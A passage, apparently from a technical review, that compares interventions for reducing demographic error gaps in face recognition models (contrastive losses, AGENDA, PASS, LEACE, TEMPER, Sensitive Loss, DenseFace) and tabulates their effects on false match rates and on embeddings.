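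The design has better controls than the Sensitive Loss experiments. The networks with and without the contrastive loss learned from the same photographs, so balanced data alone can't explain the difference. It is less clear that selecting people by demographic group helps. When Linghu and colleagues replaced ArcFace with AdaFace, using everyone in the batch reduced the coefficient on RFW from 0.94 to 0.58, while using the ten most similar people from the same group reduced it only to 0.64.

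They attribute the third variant's success to its effect on each group's most similar faces, but they measured error rates, not the spacing of the embeddings. They also report the Gini coefficient instead of each group's error rates, so readers can't see which groups improved. A direct test would measure how crowded each group's embeddings are before and after training, and check whether the groups that spread out most also had the largest fall in false matches.

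### The interventions side by side

The table also includes DenseFace, which corrects similarity scores for how crowded a face's surroundings are.

| Intervention | What happened inside | What happened to the gap | What remained uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to apparent sex or race (Hancock and colleagues) | Unknown; most matches survived the sex edit | Unknown | Size of the edit and its side effects |
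| AGENDA (Dhar and colleagues) | Linear gender prediction fell from 76.0% to 64.0% for ArcFace | At an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000, the difference in accepted pairs fell from 8 to 2 points for ArcFace | Shorter embeddings, further identity training and very few false matches |
| *PASS*, in the Idiap rerun | Gender prediction fell from 96.0% to 91.0% | Women's FMR rose from 1.8 to 2.5 times men's | Large loss of accuracy |
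| LEACE, in *TEMPER* | Men and women had the same average embedding | No change | Gender information in nonlinear form |
| PCA alone, in *TEMPER* | Gender prediction fell from 96.0% to 58.4% | Women's FMR fell from 1.8 to 1.04 times men's | Compression, and an eightfold rise in FNMR |
| *TEMPER* | Gender prediction fell from 96.0% to 57.0% | Women's FMR fell from 1.8 to 1.09 times men's | Compression, and more than twice the FNMR |
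| Sensitive Loss (Serna and colleagues) | Different-person scores became more alike across groups; ethnicity stayed visible | Standard deviation of group error rates fell by 58% for ResNet-50 on RFW | New, balanced training data |
| DeSCon, ten most similar (Linghu and colleagues) | Unknown | Gini coefficient of FMRs fell in all six comparisons | Few false matches on RFW; changes in each group's error rates |
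| DenseFace | Embeddings stayed the same; only the comparison rule changed | African FMR fell from 8.8 to 0.9 times the Caucasian rate for CosFace on RFW | Density as a stand-in for race, and tuning on RFW |
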